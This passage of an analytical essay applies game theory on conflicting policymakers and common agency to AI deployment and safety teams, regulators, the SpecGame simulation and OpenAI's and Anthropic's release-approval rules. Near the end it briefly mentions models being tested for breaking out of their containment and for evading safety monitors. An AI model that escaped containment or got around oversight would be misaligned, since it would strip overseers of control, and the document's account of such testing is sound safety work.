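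Charles Schultze, who commented on the paper, accepted the mathematics but doubted that it explained these events. The contest requires a government that keeps borrowing more to fight the central bank, and Schultze found no sign of one. The Reagan administration chose its tax cuts for other reasons, and politicians repeatedly tried to shrink the deficit while interest rates were very high. The German government didn't borrow more to defeat its central bank either. Schultze also pointed out that a government that knows the bank will get the level of demand it wants has no reason to fight over it, and can pick the deficit it likes. Nordhaus agreed with the logic but replied that the result would still be inefficient.

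Schultze's argument about the history seems stronger, and his objection also gives reason to check an assumption in the two-team example. The equilibrium of 8.8 and 3.2 arises because the deployment team treats the refusal setting as fixed when it picks its own. If the safety team instead publishes its formula, *y* = (2*x* − 8)/3, and the deployment team believes it, the deployment team knows that refusals will cancel two-thirds of any access beyond 4. Its best choice is then to stop at 4, and the safety team leaves refusals at 0. The deployment team's loss is 44 and the safety team's is 0, so both do better than at 8.8 and 3.2.

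Nordhaus reached a similar conclusion about central banks. If the bank announces a clear rule for managing demand and the government believes it, the deficit and interest rates both fall and both sides gain. They would gain more by cooperating fully, and the same is true in the two-team model when the two teams' losses are added together.

| Arrangement | *x* | *y* | Deployment team's loss | Safety team's loss | Combined loss |
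|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest (equilibrium) | 8.8 | 3.2 | 58.1 | 7.7 | 65.8 |
| Safety team publishes a rule and keeps to it | 4.0 | 0 | 44.0 | 0 | 44.0 |
| Safety team gives up its lever | 6.7 | 0 | 33.3 | 7.1 | 40.4 |
| Joint optimum with equal weights | 5.6 | 0 | 35.0 | 2.6 | 37.6 |

In the row where the safety team gives up its lever, the deployment team does as it pleases, yet even the safety team is slightly better off than in the contest. Nordhaus found that a central bank could be in this position too, and advised it in that case to "declare victory and withdraw". Whether the advice holds depends on the cost factor. With a cost factor of 1 instead of 0.5, the safety team's loss is 0.89 if it keeps its lever and 1 if it gives it up, so it should keep it. A safety team guarding a strict limit could not give up its lever on these terms, because nothing would then stop availability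 from exceeding the limit.

According to Nordhaus, the contest does the most damage when the two sides' ideals are far apart and each responds to the other almost as strongly as it can. The contest disappears if both sides want the same level of demand, or if each side's tool affects only what that side cares about, as when interest rates move only prices and the budget moves only output and employment.

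### Enough levers, and the right one for each target

A company can sometimes avoid the contest by giving the teams different targets instead of having both try to set *N*. The deployment team could be responsible for usefulness, meaning how much good help people get, and the safety team for risk, meaning how much dangerous help they get. The company can then meet both targets if it has suitable controls.

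The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen worked out in the 1950s that a policymaker needs at least as many independent levers as independent targets. Two levers that always move the targets in the same proportion count as one independent lever.

Suppose usefulness is where the company wants it but risk is 6 points too high. Each step towards stricter refusals lowers risk by 2 and usefulness by 1, so three steps solve the risk problem but leave usefulness 3 points short. Adding a cautious standing instruction doesn't help, because each step lowers risk by 4 and usefulness by 2, the same two-to-one ratio as refusals. Each step towards wider access raises usefulness by 2 and risk by 1. Four steps of stricter refusals and two steps of wider access therefore lower risk by 6 and leave usefulness unchanged.

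A policymaker with too few controls can't hit every target and has to settle for the smallest total miss. The economist Henri Theil put Tinbergen's problem in that form, and the formulas for the two teams follow his approach. But adding controls doesn't help when two bodies want different values of the same thing, because no set of controls can make *N* both 4 and 10. So before the company can divide the work between usefulness and risk, somebody must decide how much of each it will accept.

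Tinbergen's rule establishes that a solution exists, but two teams acting separately may still not find it. Mundell (1962), in *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy*, showed that the outcome depends on which policy tool each side uses for which target. He considered a country that has a fixed exchange rate and wants both full employment and balanced payments with the rest of the world. Interest rates and the government budget affect both aims, but interest rates have an additional effect on payments because higher rates attract money from abroad.

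Suppose the country has full employment but is paying out more than it receives. If it raises taxes to correct its payments, people buy fewer imports and payments balance, but unemployment rises. If it then cuts interest rates to restore jobs, spending and imports return to their old levels and the lower rates drive money abroad, so the payments deficit is worse than at the start. Each further round makes it worse. If the country instead raises interest rates to correct its payments and cuts taxes to protect jobs, the deficit shrinks each round. Mundell concluded that policymakers should pair each policy with the objective it influences most.

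The company's example behaves the same way. Suppose the safety team controls risk through refusals and the deployment team controls usefulness through access. They take turns, and each looks only at its own target. The safety team makes refusals three steps stricter, which removes the 6 points of excess risk but loses 3 points of usefulness. The deployment team widens access by a step and a half to regain those points, which adds 1.5 points of risk. The excess risk is now a quarter of what it was, and the next round cuts it to a quarter again. Without discussing it, the teams end up with refusals four steps stricter and access two steps wider.

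If the pairing is reversed, the safety team controls risk through access and the deployment team controls usefulness through refusals. The safety team must narrow access by six steps to remove 6 points of risk, which lowers usefulness by 12. The deployment team then loosens refusals by twelve steps to restore usefulness, which adds 24 points of risk, four times the original error.

| Excess risk after | Refusals control risk, access controls usefulness | Access controls risk, refusals control usefulness |
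|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 6 |
| Round 1 | 1.5 | 24 |
| Round 2 | 0.4 | 96 |
| Round 3 | 0.1 | 384 |

In practice, somebody would step in well before round 3. But the teams in the right-hand column want the same two things as the teams in the middle column and have the same controls. Each team corrects its own target perfectly, and none is careless or hostile.

The right pairing depends on how strongly each control affects one target relative to the other, so the control with the largest effect on a target isn't always the best one to use for it. Suppose one step of access changes usefulness by 3 and risk by 2, while one step of refusal changes usefulness by 2 and risk by 1. Access has the larger effect on both, but refusals affect usefulness twice as much as risk, while access affects it only one and a half times as much. If refusals control usefulness and access controls risk, the error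 shrinks to three-quarters of its size each round, whereas with the opposite pairing it grows by a third.

A wrong pairing can also go unnoticed. Mundell pointed out that in some conditions both levers need to move in the same direction whichever pairing is in force. This is true for a company that begins with a very cautious release, because risk and usefulness are both well below the levels it would accept. Under either pairing, the teams widen access and loosen refusals, and results improve. The wrong pairing causes trouble only later, when risk is too high but usefulness is not, and by then the teams may have had months of apparent success.

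To choose the pairing, a company has to know roughly how much each lever affects each target. It could measure both effects by changing one setting at a time for a small group of users. Short trials might mislead, though. Mundell's *Fiscal and Monetary Policy for Internal and External Balance* reports the common objection that a rise in interest rates may attract a certain amount of foreign money once, after which the flow stops. Closing the accounts of abusive users might similarly reduce risk for only a few weeks, until they open new ones. The access lever would then look strong in the first month but be the wrong one to rely on.

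### When each team waits for the other

Even when both teams know that they are in a wasteful contest, they may be unable to get out of it. Suppose they are at *x* = 8.8 and *y* = 3.2 and would both like to move to *x* = 5.6 and *y* = 0. If the deployment team will narrow access only after refusals have loosened, and the safety team will loosen refusals only after access has narrowed, each waits for the other to move first.

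Caution is reasonable because a team that moves alone increases its own loss. If the deployment team narrows access to 5.6 while refusals stay at 3.2, availability drops to 2.4 and the deployment team's loss rises from 58.08 to 73.44. If the safety team loosens refusals to 0 while access stays at 8.8, availability rises to 8.8 and the safety team's loss triples from 7.68 to 23.04. In both cases, the team that moves first bears an extra loss of 15.36 until the other team moves too.

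Nordhaus described this trap for governments and central banks. A government might be glad to cut its deficit if the central bank lowered interest rates at the same time to protect jobs. But the bank may want to see that the cuts last, may be unsure of their effect, or may prefer to wait until the slowdown arrives. The government then faces a recession before interest rates fall, perhaps with an election in between. It may leave the deficit alone, even though both sides would prefer a smaller one with lower interest rates.

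He supported this with US data from 1955 to 1994, in which interest rates responded slowly to inflation and unemployment and showed almost no direct response to the budget. He also simulated the deficit cuts that Congress passed in 1993 and found that unemployment was about half a percentage point higher after two years if the central bank waited for results. He estimated that coordinating such a package would add $100 billion to $300 billion of output over a decade.

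Those figures are shaky, and Nordhaus himself listed many reservations about them. Schultze thought the gain looked large partly because Nordhaus compared the actual central bank with one that held unemployment perfectly steady, which would have required violent swings in interest rates. He also noted that the American economy had done very well since the 1993 cuts. Stanley Fischer, the other commentator, called the explanation highly implausible. He suggested that politicians avoid cutting deficits because raising taxes and cutting spending are painful in themselves. He quoted the head of the US central bank telling Congress in 1990 that he would expect to ease policy if it passed a credible budget deal, which sounds more like bargaining than waiting. The trap is possible, but the record doesn't show that it kept deficits high.

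The deployment team should probably move first, because it would recover sooner from a wait for the other side. If the losses are weekly, the deployment team gains 23.04 a week once both have moved, and the safety team gains 5.12. Whichever team moves first would lose about 61 if it had to wait four weeks for the other. The deployment team would recover that in under three weeks and the safety team in twelve. If the company judges its teams every quarter, the safety team would hardly have broken even by its review, so it has good reason to hold back.

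Smaller steps reduce what the deployment team risks by trusting the safety team. If the deployment team first narrows access by only 0.4 and waits for the safety team to loosen refusals by 0.4, its loss rises by just 0.24 in the meantime. Eight such exchanges complete the move, and the last and riskiest exposes the deployment team to an extra loss of 1.36. If the safety team fails to respond at any point, the deployment team can stop, having risked very little.

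This works only if the two controls take effect at similar speeds. Ralph Bryant, another economist in the discussion of Nordhaus's paper, observed that budget changes have their largest effect within the first few quarters, while interest rate changes take 12 to 15 months on average. Even a central bank that responded at once would be too late to prevent the initial slump. An AI company has the same difficulty if its deployment team can change an access list in an afternoon but its safety team can loosen refusals only by retraining the system. The safety team would have to start work weeks or months before access narrows, then hold the finished version so that both changes take effect on the same day.

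## Models of several regulators acting on one developer

In the two-team model, the AI system followed its settings. A developer that answers to outside regulators makes its own choices, and it may pay a fine or leave the market rather than comply. Each regulator therefore has to predict how the developer will respond to all of them at once.

### One developer, several sets of penalties

*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) sets out a general theory of this problem. Its principals act at the same time, without consulting one another. Each announces rewards or penalties that depend on results, and the agent then picks an action or refuses to take part. The agent cares only about the total. If one regulator will fine a developer 6 for some version of its model and another will fine it 5, the developer treats the two as a single fine of 11.

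*Both eyes open* (2023) models a market in which government-licensed private regulators compete for AI companies' business, so each company picks its own regulator. A developer usually can't choose its public regulators this way, and one that faces both a privacy regulator and a fairness regulator has to deal with both.

Suppose the developer can release one of four versions of a model. The numbers are invented, and money and harm are measured on the same scale.

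| Version | Developer's profit | Privacy harm | Fairness harm | Profit minus both harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Private | 8 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Fair | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Careful | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The last column shows what the developer keeps if each regulator sets its fine equal to the harm it oversees. The developer picks the careful version, which also has the highest combined value, even though neither regulator considered the other's aim. With the privacy fines alone, it would keep 7 from the private version and 4 from the careful one, so it would pick the private version and leave the fairness problem in place.

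Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, studied cases in which several principals try to influence one agent and know what each option is worth to everyone. They proved that if each principal's offers reflect how much it prefers one option to another, the outcome is efficient, meaning that no other option has a higher combined value. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman (1997), in *Common Agency and Coordination*, extended the result to more general preferences, where one party's loss can't simply be set against another's gain.

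Inefficient outcomes are also possible, even when everyone is well informed. In an example from *Menu Auctions*, two bidders want something that the seller can split in two. The best split is worth 12 to them together, while giving everything to one bidder is worth at most 8. Suppose each bids 7 for the whole and nothing for either half. Neither can then do better by changing only its own bid, because neither values a half enough to outbid the other's 7. The seller gives everything to one bidder, a loss of 4 compared with the best split. Two regulators could reach a similarly inefficient outcome if each gives the developer credit only for adopting its own standard in full, and none for a mixed design that would suit both better.

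Applying the theory to fines raises a further difficulty. In the theory, a principal pays for the rewards it offers, so it has a reason to keep them in proportion, but a regulator may lose nothing by raising a fine. In the table, the privacy regulator could triple its fines as a precaution, and the developer would still release the careful version and keep 1. If both regulators tripled their fines, every version would make a loss, so the developer would withdraw and the public would lose a worthwhile product.

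Competition through rewards carries the opposite danger. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, reports that when two equally strong principals compete for one agent, the agent ends up with all the profit. The same might happen to two governments offering subsidies to one AI laboratory.

### When the developer's effort is hidden

Regulators usually can't see everything a developer does. They may learn how many incidents a model caused but not how hard the engineers worked to prevent them. Incidents also depend on luck, so a risk-averse developer will want something in return for accepting penalties based on them.

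*Common Agency* is mainly about separate principals who share one agent and can't see what it does. Bernheim and Whinston showed that these principals can do as well as a united group when the agent doesn't mind risk, doesn't care which action it takes, or already prefers the action the principals jointly want. In these cases, a united group would lose nothing from being unable to see the agent's actions. In other cases, as long as the agent's response changes smoothly with the offers, separate principals can't reach the outcome they would have chosen together, so their failure to cooperate adds to the loss that hidden effort already causes.

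A small calculation shows how the extra loss arises. Suppose each unit of safety effort is worth 12 to the regulators combined, and *e* units cost the developer *e*²/2. The regulators can't observe effort, so they pay *s* for each unit of measured safety, which is effort plus luck. The developer chooses *e* = *s*, where one more unit would cost as much as it earns. It also needs 0.25*s*² to make up for the uncertainty in its income. Regulators acting together would maximise 12*s* − 0.5*s*² − 0.25*s*², which gives *s* = 8.

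Now suppose there are two regulators and each values a unit of effort at 6. In equilibrium each offers 3 per unit, so the developer supplies only 6 units. Neither regulator gains by offering more, because it counts only its own benefit of 6 per unit and the 3 that the other regulator pays, and 9*s* − 0.75*s*² is greatest at *s* = 6. It ignores the other regulator's net gain of 3 per unit.

| Number of regulators | Each one's offer | Developer's effort | Combined net benefit |
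|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 48 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 45 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 40.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 36 |

The regulators in each row want the same thing, and their combined valuation of it is the same in every row. If the developer didn't mind risk, their offers would total 12 regardless of the number of regulators. The shortfall is a form of free-riding, since each regulator gets only part of the benefit of a stronger incentive but bears all of the added cost.

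However, the principals don't overpay for the effort they get. Bernheim and Whinston proved that their combined payment scheme is always the cheapest one that would produce the agent's chosen action. If a cheaper scheme would produce the same action, any principal could make an offer that cancels the others' and puts the cheaper scheme in their place, so the more expensive one wouldn't last. In this respect, regulators who use payments are better off than the deployment and safety teams, whose opposing settings wasted work.

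Bernheim and Whinston also proposed two remedies for principals who can't cooperate directly. An outside party could pay each principal according to results, so that the joint outcome is the best one for each of them. Or the principals could make all their offers to an intermediary, which alone would deal with the agent. For regulators, the first remedy might be a treasury that ties agency budgets to shared results, and the second a single licensing office. The first would fail if the treasury made side deals with the developer, and the second would fail if the regulators did.

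These results are hard to turn into a forecast for a particular group of regulators. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) notes that the equilibria of common agency are difficult to characterise because a principal's best response can jump rather than change gradually. A simulation can at least show what happens in one specified case.

### A simulated builder and two regulators

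*Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Yaghini, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents an early simulation of this kind, called SpecGame. A builder wants to train an accurate model. A fairness regulator limits how differently the model may treat groups of people, and a privacy regulator limits how much it may reveal about the people in its training data. The two limits together form the specification.

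The privacy limit uses differential privacy, a method that adds random noise so that a model depends very little on any one person's data. A privacy budget, ε, sets the strength of this protection. Roughly, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where *e* is about 2.718. A lower budget means stronger privacy.

Each player tries to minimise a loss:

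- Fairness regulator: the amount by which the measured gap between groups exceeds its limit, or 0 if the model complies.
- Privacy regulator: the amount by which the measured privacy budget exceeds its limit, or 0 if the model complies.
- Builder: the model's error rate, plus the penalties from both regulators converted into the same units as error.

Each penalty is the amount by which the model exceeds the regulator's limit, multiplied by a scale factor that the regulator chooses. For two sets of face photographs, Yaghini and colleagues estimated that one unit of fairness penalty adds as much to the builder's loss as a 0.3 increase in the error rate, and one unit of privacy penalty as much as a 0.01 increase. Suppose a model exceeds the fairness limit by 0.05 and the privacy limit by 2. With both scale factors at 1, the penalties add 0.015 and 0.02 to the builder's loss, so the builder will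 break both limits if doing so makes the model more than 3.5 percentage points more accurate. With both factors at 3, it would need a gain of more than 10.5 points. If the penalties are too low, the builder will accept them and keep breaking the limits, but it will leave if they are too high.

To find where the game settles, Yaghini and colleagues wrote a procedure called ParetoPlay:

1. Before the game, they train many versions of the model with different fairness and privacy settings, and measure the error, fairness gap and privacy budget of each.
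2. They keep the versions that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. These form the Pareto frontier, a map of the available trade-offs that all three players share.
3. The regulators announce their specification. The players then take turns, using the map to estimate their losses. Each regulator adjusts only its own setting, while the builder can adjust both.
4. After each move, they train a new model at the chosen settings and add its results to the map.

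The shared map works like a traffic light, which lets drivers coordinate without talking to one another. Game theorists call the result a correlated equilibrium, in which everyone receives a common signal and nobody gains by ignoring it while the others follow it. Yaghini and colleagues proved that ParetoPlay reaches such an equilibrium.

The regulators and the developer don't need to use the same data, as long as their datasets are samples of the same kind of thing. In one run, the regulators used one collection of face photographs and the developer used another. The developer's model was about 2 percentage points more accurate than the regulators' version, but fairness and privacy changed in much the same way in both.

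Sharing a map also rules out one of the main failures, an outcome that every player could improve on, like the one the deployment and safety teams reached. This can't happen in SpecGame because the players move along the Pareto frontier. The model therefore can't be used to measure how much separate regulators would waste by working against each other, though it can show which of the efficient outcomes they reach and who gains from it.

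### What the simulation found

Yaghini and colleagues first ran the game without penalties, on three sets of face photographs and one of handwritten digits. The models met the specification at the start, but the builder then changed the settings to improve accuracy. All four games ended with a violation of either the fairness or the privacy limit, because without penalties the builder's loss included only error. The digits model violated the privacy limit but ended up fairer than the regulator had required. The fairness measure used there compared accuracy between groups, so it partly matched the builder's own aim.

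The order of moves also mattered. When the builder moved first, its model was on average 5 percentage points more accurate and answered 5 percentage points more of its queries. Privacy suffered far more than fairness. The fairness gap grew by only 0.02, but the privacy budget rose by 4, which multiplies the worst-case factor by about 55 because the budget is an exponent.

Theory predicts a first-mover advantage. Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, modelled one regulator and one company that move in turn. They cite a general result that a player who moves first does at least as well as in any equilibrium where both move simultaneously, provided that the second player breaks ties in the first player's favour. SpecGame estimates the size of the advantage for one task. Yaghini and colleagues conclude from this estimate that regulators should state their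 requirements first. Their advice seems sound, because a regulator that waits until a company has spent months training a model is no longer moving first.

On one set of face photographs, a fairness penalty factor of 3 and a privacy penalty factor of 1.5 removed the fairness violations without reducing accuracy, but the model answered fewer queries. The training method lets a model decline a query when an answer would be unfair, and a lower fairness factor allowed it to answer up to 8% more queries. People whose queries are declined may well mind, but neither regulator's loss includes the effect on them.

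### How one penalty can disturb another target

In practice, regulators don't know how much a fine matters to a company, so they may have to correct their penalties as they go. Yaghini and colleagues simulated this in three phases, letting the game settle in each before changing the penalties.

| Phase | Fairness factor | Privacy factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Many games exceeded the fairness limit, by about 6% |
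| 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | No fairness violations, but larger privacy violations |
| 3 | 3.0 | 4.5 | The last privacy violation disappeared |

In the second phase, privacy got worse even though the privacy penalty had tripled. Yaghini and colleagues don't explain why. The most likely reason is that the fairness penalty interfered with the privacy regulator's target. A builder that has to close the gap between groups may lose accuracy or have to turn away more queries. It can recover some of this loss by adding less noise, which uses up more of the privacy budget. Privacy then gets worse if the gain is worth more to the builder than the extra fine.

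The experiment can't confirm this, since both penalties rose together. The search procedure might be responsible instead, because a larger penalty also makes a regulator take larger steps, and it may overshoot. In other runs, very high privacy penalties sometimes led to worse privacy, with privacy budgets about 0.25 higher on average, especially when the fairness penalty was low. But in the third phase a still higher privacy penalty solved the problem, which overshooting doesn't easily explain. A better test would be to raise only the fairness penalty and measure privacy.

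If the cross-effect is real, the regulators did roughly what Mundell's well-paired policymakers do. Each corrected its own target, and the disturbance this caused the other was small enough to fix. The simulation needed only two corrections, but real agencies might take a year over each one, and the developer could keep breaking the privacy limit meanwhile. A regulator planning to raise its penalties should therefore warn the others first.

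### How far SpecGame applies to large AI models

These experiments used small image classifiers that guessed a person's gender, detected a smile or read a digit. Training many versions of such a model to measure the trade-offs takes little compute. A developer of frontier models may need months for one training run, so it would have far fewer data points. The regulators and the developer would probably also disagree about how to interpret them.

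The game also requires harms that a regulator can measure. A gap between groups is fairly easy to measure once everyone accepts the definition. Even privacy is difficult to measure, because differential privacy guards against rare failures that tests on a finished model are very unlikely to find, so a real privacy regulator would have to rely on the builder's training records. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much a chatbot manipulates people or helps them build weapons.

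The penalty factors don't transfer. Yaghini and colleagues found that frontiers differ between tasks, and they warn that a recommendation based on guessing age might be useless or too strict for guessing gender. The kind of mistake to look for may still carry over, such as judging a penalty only by its effect on its intended target.

### When regulation falls on only one stage of development

SpecGame has a single builder, but often one company trains a general model and another adapts it for a particular use. Different regulators may oversee the two companies. For example, a health regulator may have authority over a firm that sells a diagnostic tool but none over the company that trained the underlying model.

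*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one regulator and two firms, and shows that a safety requirement on the second firm alone can make the final product less safe. The first firm, the generalist, brings the technology to safety level *a*. The second, the specialist, then raises it to a final level, *b*. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the firms share the revenue. In the simplest version, revenue equals *b*, the generalist's work costs *a*² and the specialist's costs (*b* − *a*)².

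If the firms split the revenue equally, each stops investing when another unit of safety would cost more than its half of the revenue. The generalist reaches 0.25 and the specialist adds 0.25, so the product ends up at 0.5. The table shows what happens when a regulator sets a minimum for the final product.

| Minimum for the specialist | Generalist's safety level | Final safety level | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
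|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |

In Laufer and colleagues' example, the minimum is 0.49, which the firms were already exceeding. Because the generalist knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever happens, it can stop spending on safety and still collect half the revenue. The specialist then does all the safety work and barely breaks even. With an equal split of revenue, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and the lowest minimums in that range do the most damage. Below 0.375, the generalist would lose too much revenue by stopping, so it keeps spending as before.

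A requirement therefore backfires in this way only if it falls on the specialist alone and is lower than the level of safety the firms would reach without it, though not so low that the generalist ignores it. Both firms must also share in the revenue and the work. Laufer and colleagues proved that, with these cost formulas, a requirement that backfires exists for every split of the revenue that gives both firms a share.

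Requirements on both firms can work much better. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, the final product is twice as safe as it would be without regulation. With an equal split, each firm's profit also rises, from 0.188 to 0.25. The firms couldn't have achieved this by promise alone, because once the generalist had done its part, the specialist would have earned more by doing less than it had agreed. Regulation removes that incentive, which may help explain why companies sometimes ask for it.

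Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games in which the firms invest in performance as well as safety. Weak requirements aimed mainly at the specialist again backfired, and the firms did best when both faced requirements. In another example with one generalist and three specialists, a requirement on the specialists alone made two of the three specialists' products less safe. Adding a requirement for the generalist prevented this.

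All of this assumes perfect enforcement and a single scale of safety, on which the specialist can make up for anything the generalist leaves undone. A single scale may be reasonable for rude or biased answers, which a specialist can reduce with further training and filters. It is much less reasonable for dangerous knowledge in the underlying model, which a specialist may be unable to remove. The analysis also assumes that customers notice safety and pay for it. If they didn't, neither firm would invest in safety without regulation, so a weak requirement could not reduce that investment.

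The model has only one regulator, so applying it to several is an inference, though a fairly direct one. Two regulators with authority over different stages could together produce the outcome in the 0.49 row if one sets a modest requirement for the specialist while the other is still deciding what to require of the generalist. The health regulator could avoid the trap on its own by setting its minimum above the level the firms would reach anyway, but it would have to know that level. In the table, a minimum of 0.60 leaves the specialist with no profit.

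## Who approves a release inside an AI company

To predict how a developer will respond to a fine, a regulator needs to know who makes the developer's decisions. OpenAI's leadership decides whether to release a model, while at Anthropic the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide together. Both companies also have advisers and board members, but few of them can stop a release, and those who can depend largely on the executives for information.

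The table shows the two companies' published rules as of late 2026. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta have their own procedures, which may differ from both.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Gathers the evidence | Preparedness team and other safety staff | Internal experts, who draft a Risk Report |
| Advises | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who comment on the draft, and usually some outside experts |
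| Decides | Leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Can stop or reverse the decision | The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a launch; the 2023 plan also let the board reverse decisions | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve in one special case; the policy gives them no other veto over a release |
| If they disagree | Leadership can reject the group's advice | Not public for a split between the chief executive and the officer |
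| Covers internal use | Yes, with a safety review beforehand | Yes for models that add significant risk, though the published analysis can come afterwards |
| Covers training | Yes, with extra safeguards for the most dangerous models | Partly: the officer approves "relevant" development decisions |

Executives don't have to follow the advice of anyone in the "Advises" row. At OpenAI, only the board and its committee have a veto outside management. At Anthropic, any veto outside management depends on the argument executives use to justify going ahead.

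### OpenAI's advisers and the committee that can delay a launch

OpenAI announced its first arrangement in December 2023, in a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. A Preparedness team would test models, monitor and forecast risks, and send regular reports to a new Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company. The team would also collect proposals for safeguards from other groups, such as security and policy research. OpenAI said the advisory group would help the leadership and the board prepare for safety decisions. The group could only advise. Executives made the decisions, and the board could reverse them only afterward.

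According to Peters in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, OpenAI decided in September 2024 to make its Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board, with authority to delay a launch over safety concerns. The committee itself had recommended the change after a 90-day review. Its chair was Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, and its members included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency.

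However, a launch goes ahead unless the committee uses this veto, so its members must act against a plan that is already under way. They also learn about a model's safety tests from company leadership, in briefings on major releases. As a result, they probably share many of the leadership's blind spots, and they might never hear about a release that executives don't consider major.

In 2025, OpenAI put all governance of safety under its Safety Advisory Group, a spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete (*Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*). Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group. Its leaders serve rotating one-year terms, which the spokesperson said balanced continuity with fresh perspectives. Such short terms may also weaken the chair, who will soon need another job from the executives the group advises.

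Under the changes in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group now reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The framework defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model at the High level until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Whether the safeguards are sufficient is a matter of judgement, and the leadership can reject the group's view.

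In May 2026, OpenAI added a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. It covers severe harms, including any single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI must write down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. If further training materially changes what a model can do, OpenAI may have to reassess it and update the report that EU law requires. This partly addresses the problem of a product team retraining a model after a safety group has approved it, though OpenAI is the first to judge whether the change is material.

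Under the same framework, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides OpenAI's models in the European Union, also oversees these risks for EU purposes. But the framework has no procedure for cases where that board finds a risk unacceptable and the leadership in the United States doesn't. It covers internal use only where a model might get around human oversight.

After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began changing its rules again, and by 18 August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In the meantime, the company was tightening network access and permissions across its research systems (eWeek, 2026, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*). No finished version of the new framework seems to have appeared by the start of December.

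That summer, it also became less clear who gathers the evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because a team can keep its name while its members and duties change.

By November, OpenAI's safety reviews before each new stage drew on some new evidence. The company now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the systems that contain them, and it measures how reliably its monitors detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It is less definite about who checks the conclusions. Its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. If the group doesn't see every decision, whoever chooses which ones it sees has some control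 over the result.

### Anthropic's two signatures and one special case

Anthropic sets its approval rules in a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The version that took effect in July 2026 ties formal approval not to each release but to Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues check it for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what the company may develop or deploy. If Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate risk analysis for that model.

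The officer is a staff member who approves relevant development and deployment decisions, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure safety work gets enough resources, and interprets unclear passages in the policy. If a release needs signatures from both the chief executive and the officer, the officer can veto it. But the policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between them, and it doesn't specify who can appoint or dismiss the officer. An officer who works under the chief executive may find it hard to refuse to sign. Both also rely on the same report, which makes the second signature a weaker check.

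The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of a decision after the two executives have made it. The trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. However, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report if what the company calls marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. In such an analysis, Anthropic might accept that AI systems like its own are dangerous, but argue that releasing its model adds little danger because rivals already offer similar ones.

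This rule depends on the executives' reasoning rather than on how dangerous the model is. They need nobody else's consent if they conclude that a very powerful model is safe in itself, but they need two more approvals if they admit that it is dangerous and argue that rivals' models are too. This gives them a reason to prefer the first conclusion, and the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the comparison with rivals played a "major role". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February version by the AI governance research centre GovAI, described the rule as covering decisions "partly based" on marginal risk. That would be a stronger safeguard, because it would also cover decisions in which the comparison played only a minor part.

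In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi lists vetoes for the board and the trust over big advances in capability among the few commitments that seem to matter. He also calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The second description is more accurate, because a big advance doesn't by itself trigger the board's veto. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, the trust is consulted, and the board has the final say. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since 2023, five of them in 2026, so the board's power over changes may matter as much as a veto over a single release.

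In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. The trust cannot reject a release. Anthropic must arrange any review the trust requests, whether public or private. Without such a request, an outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the report also leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions.

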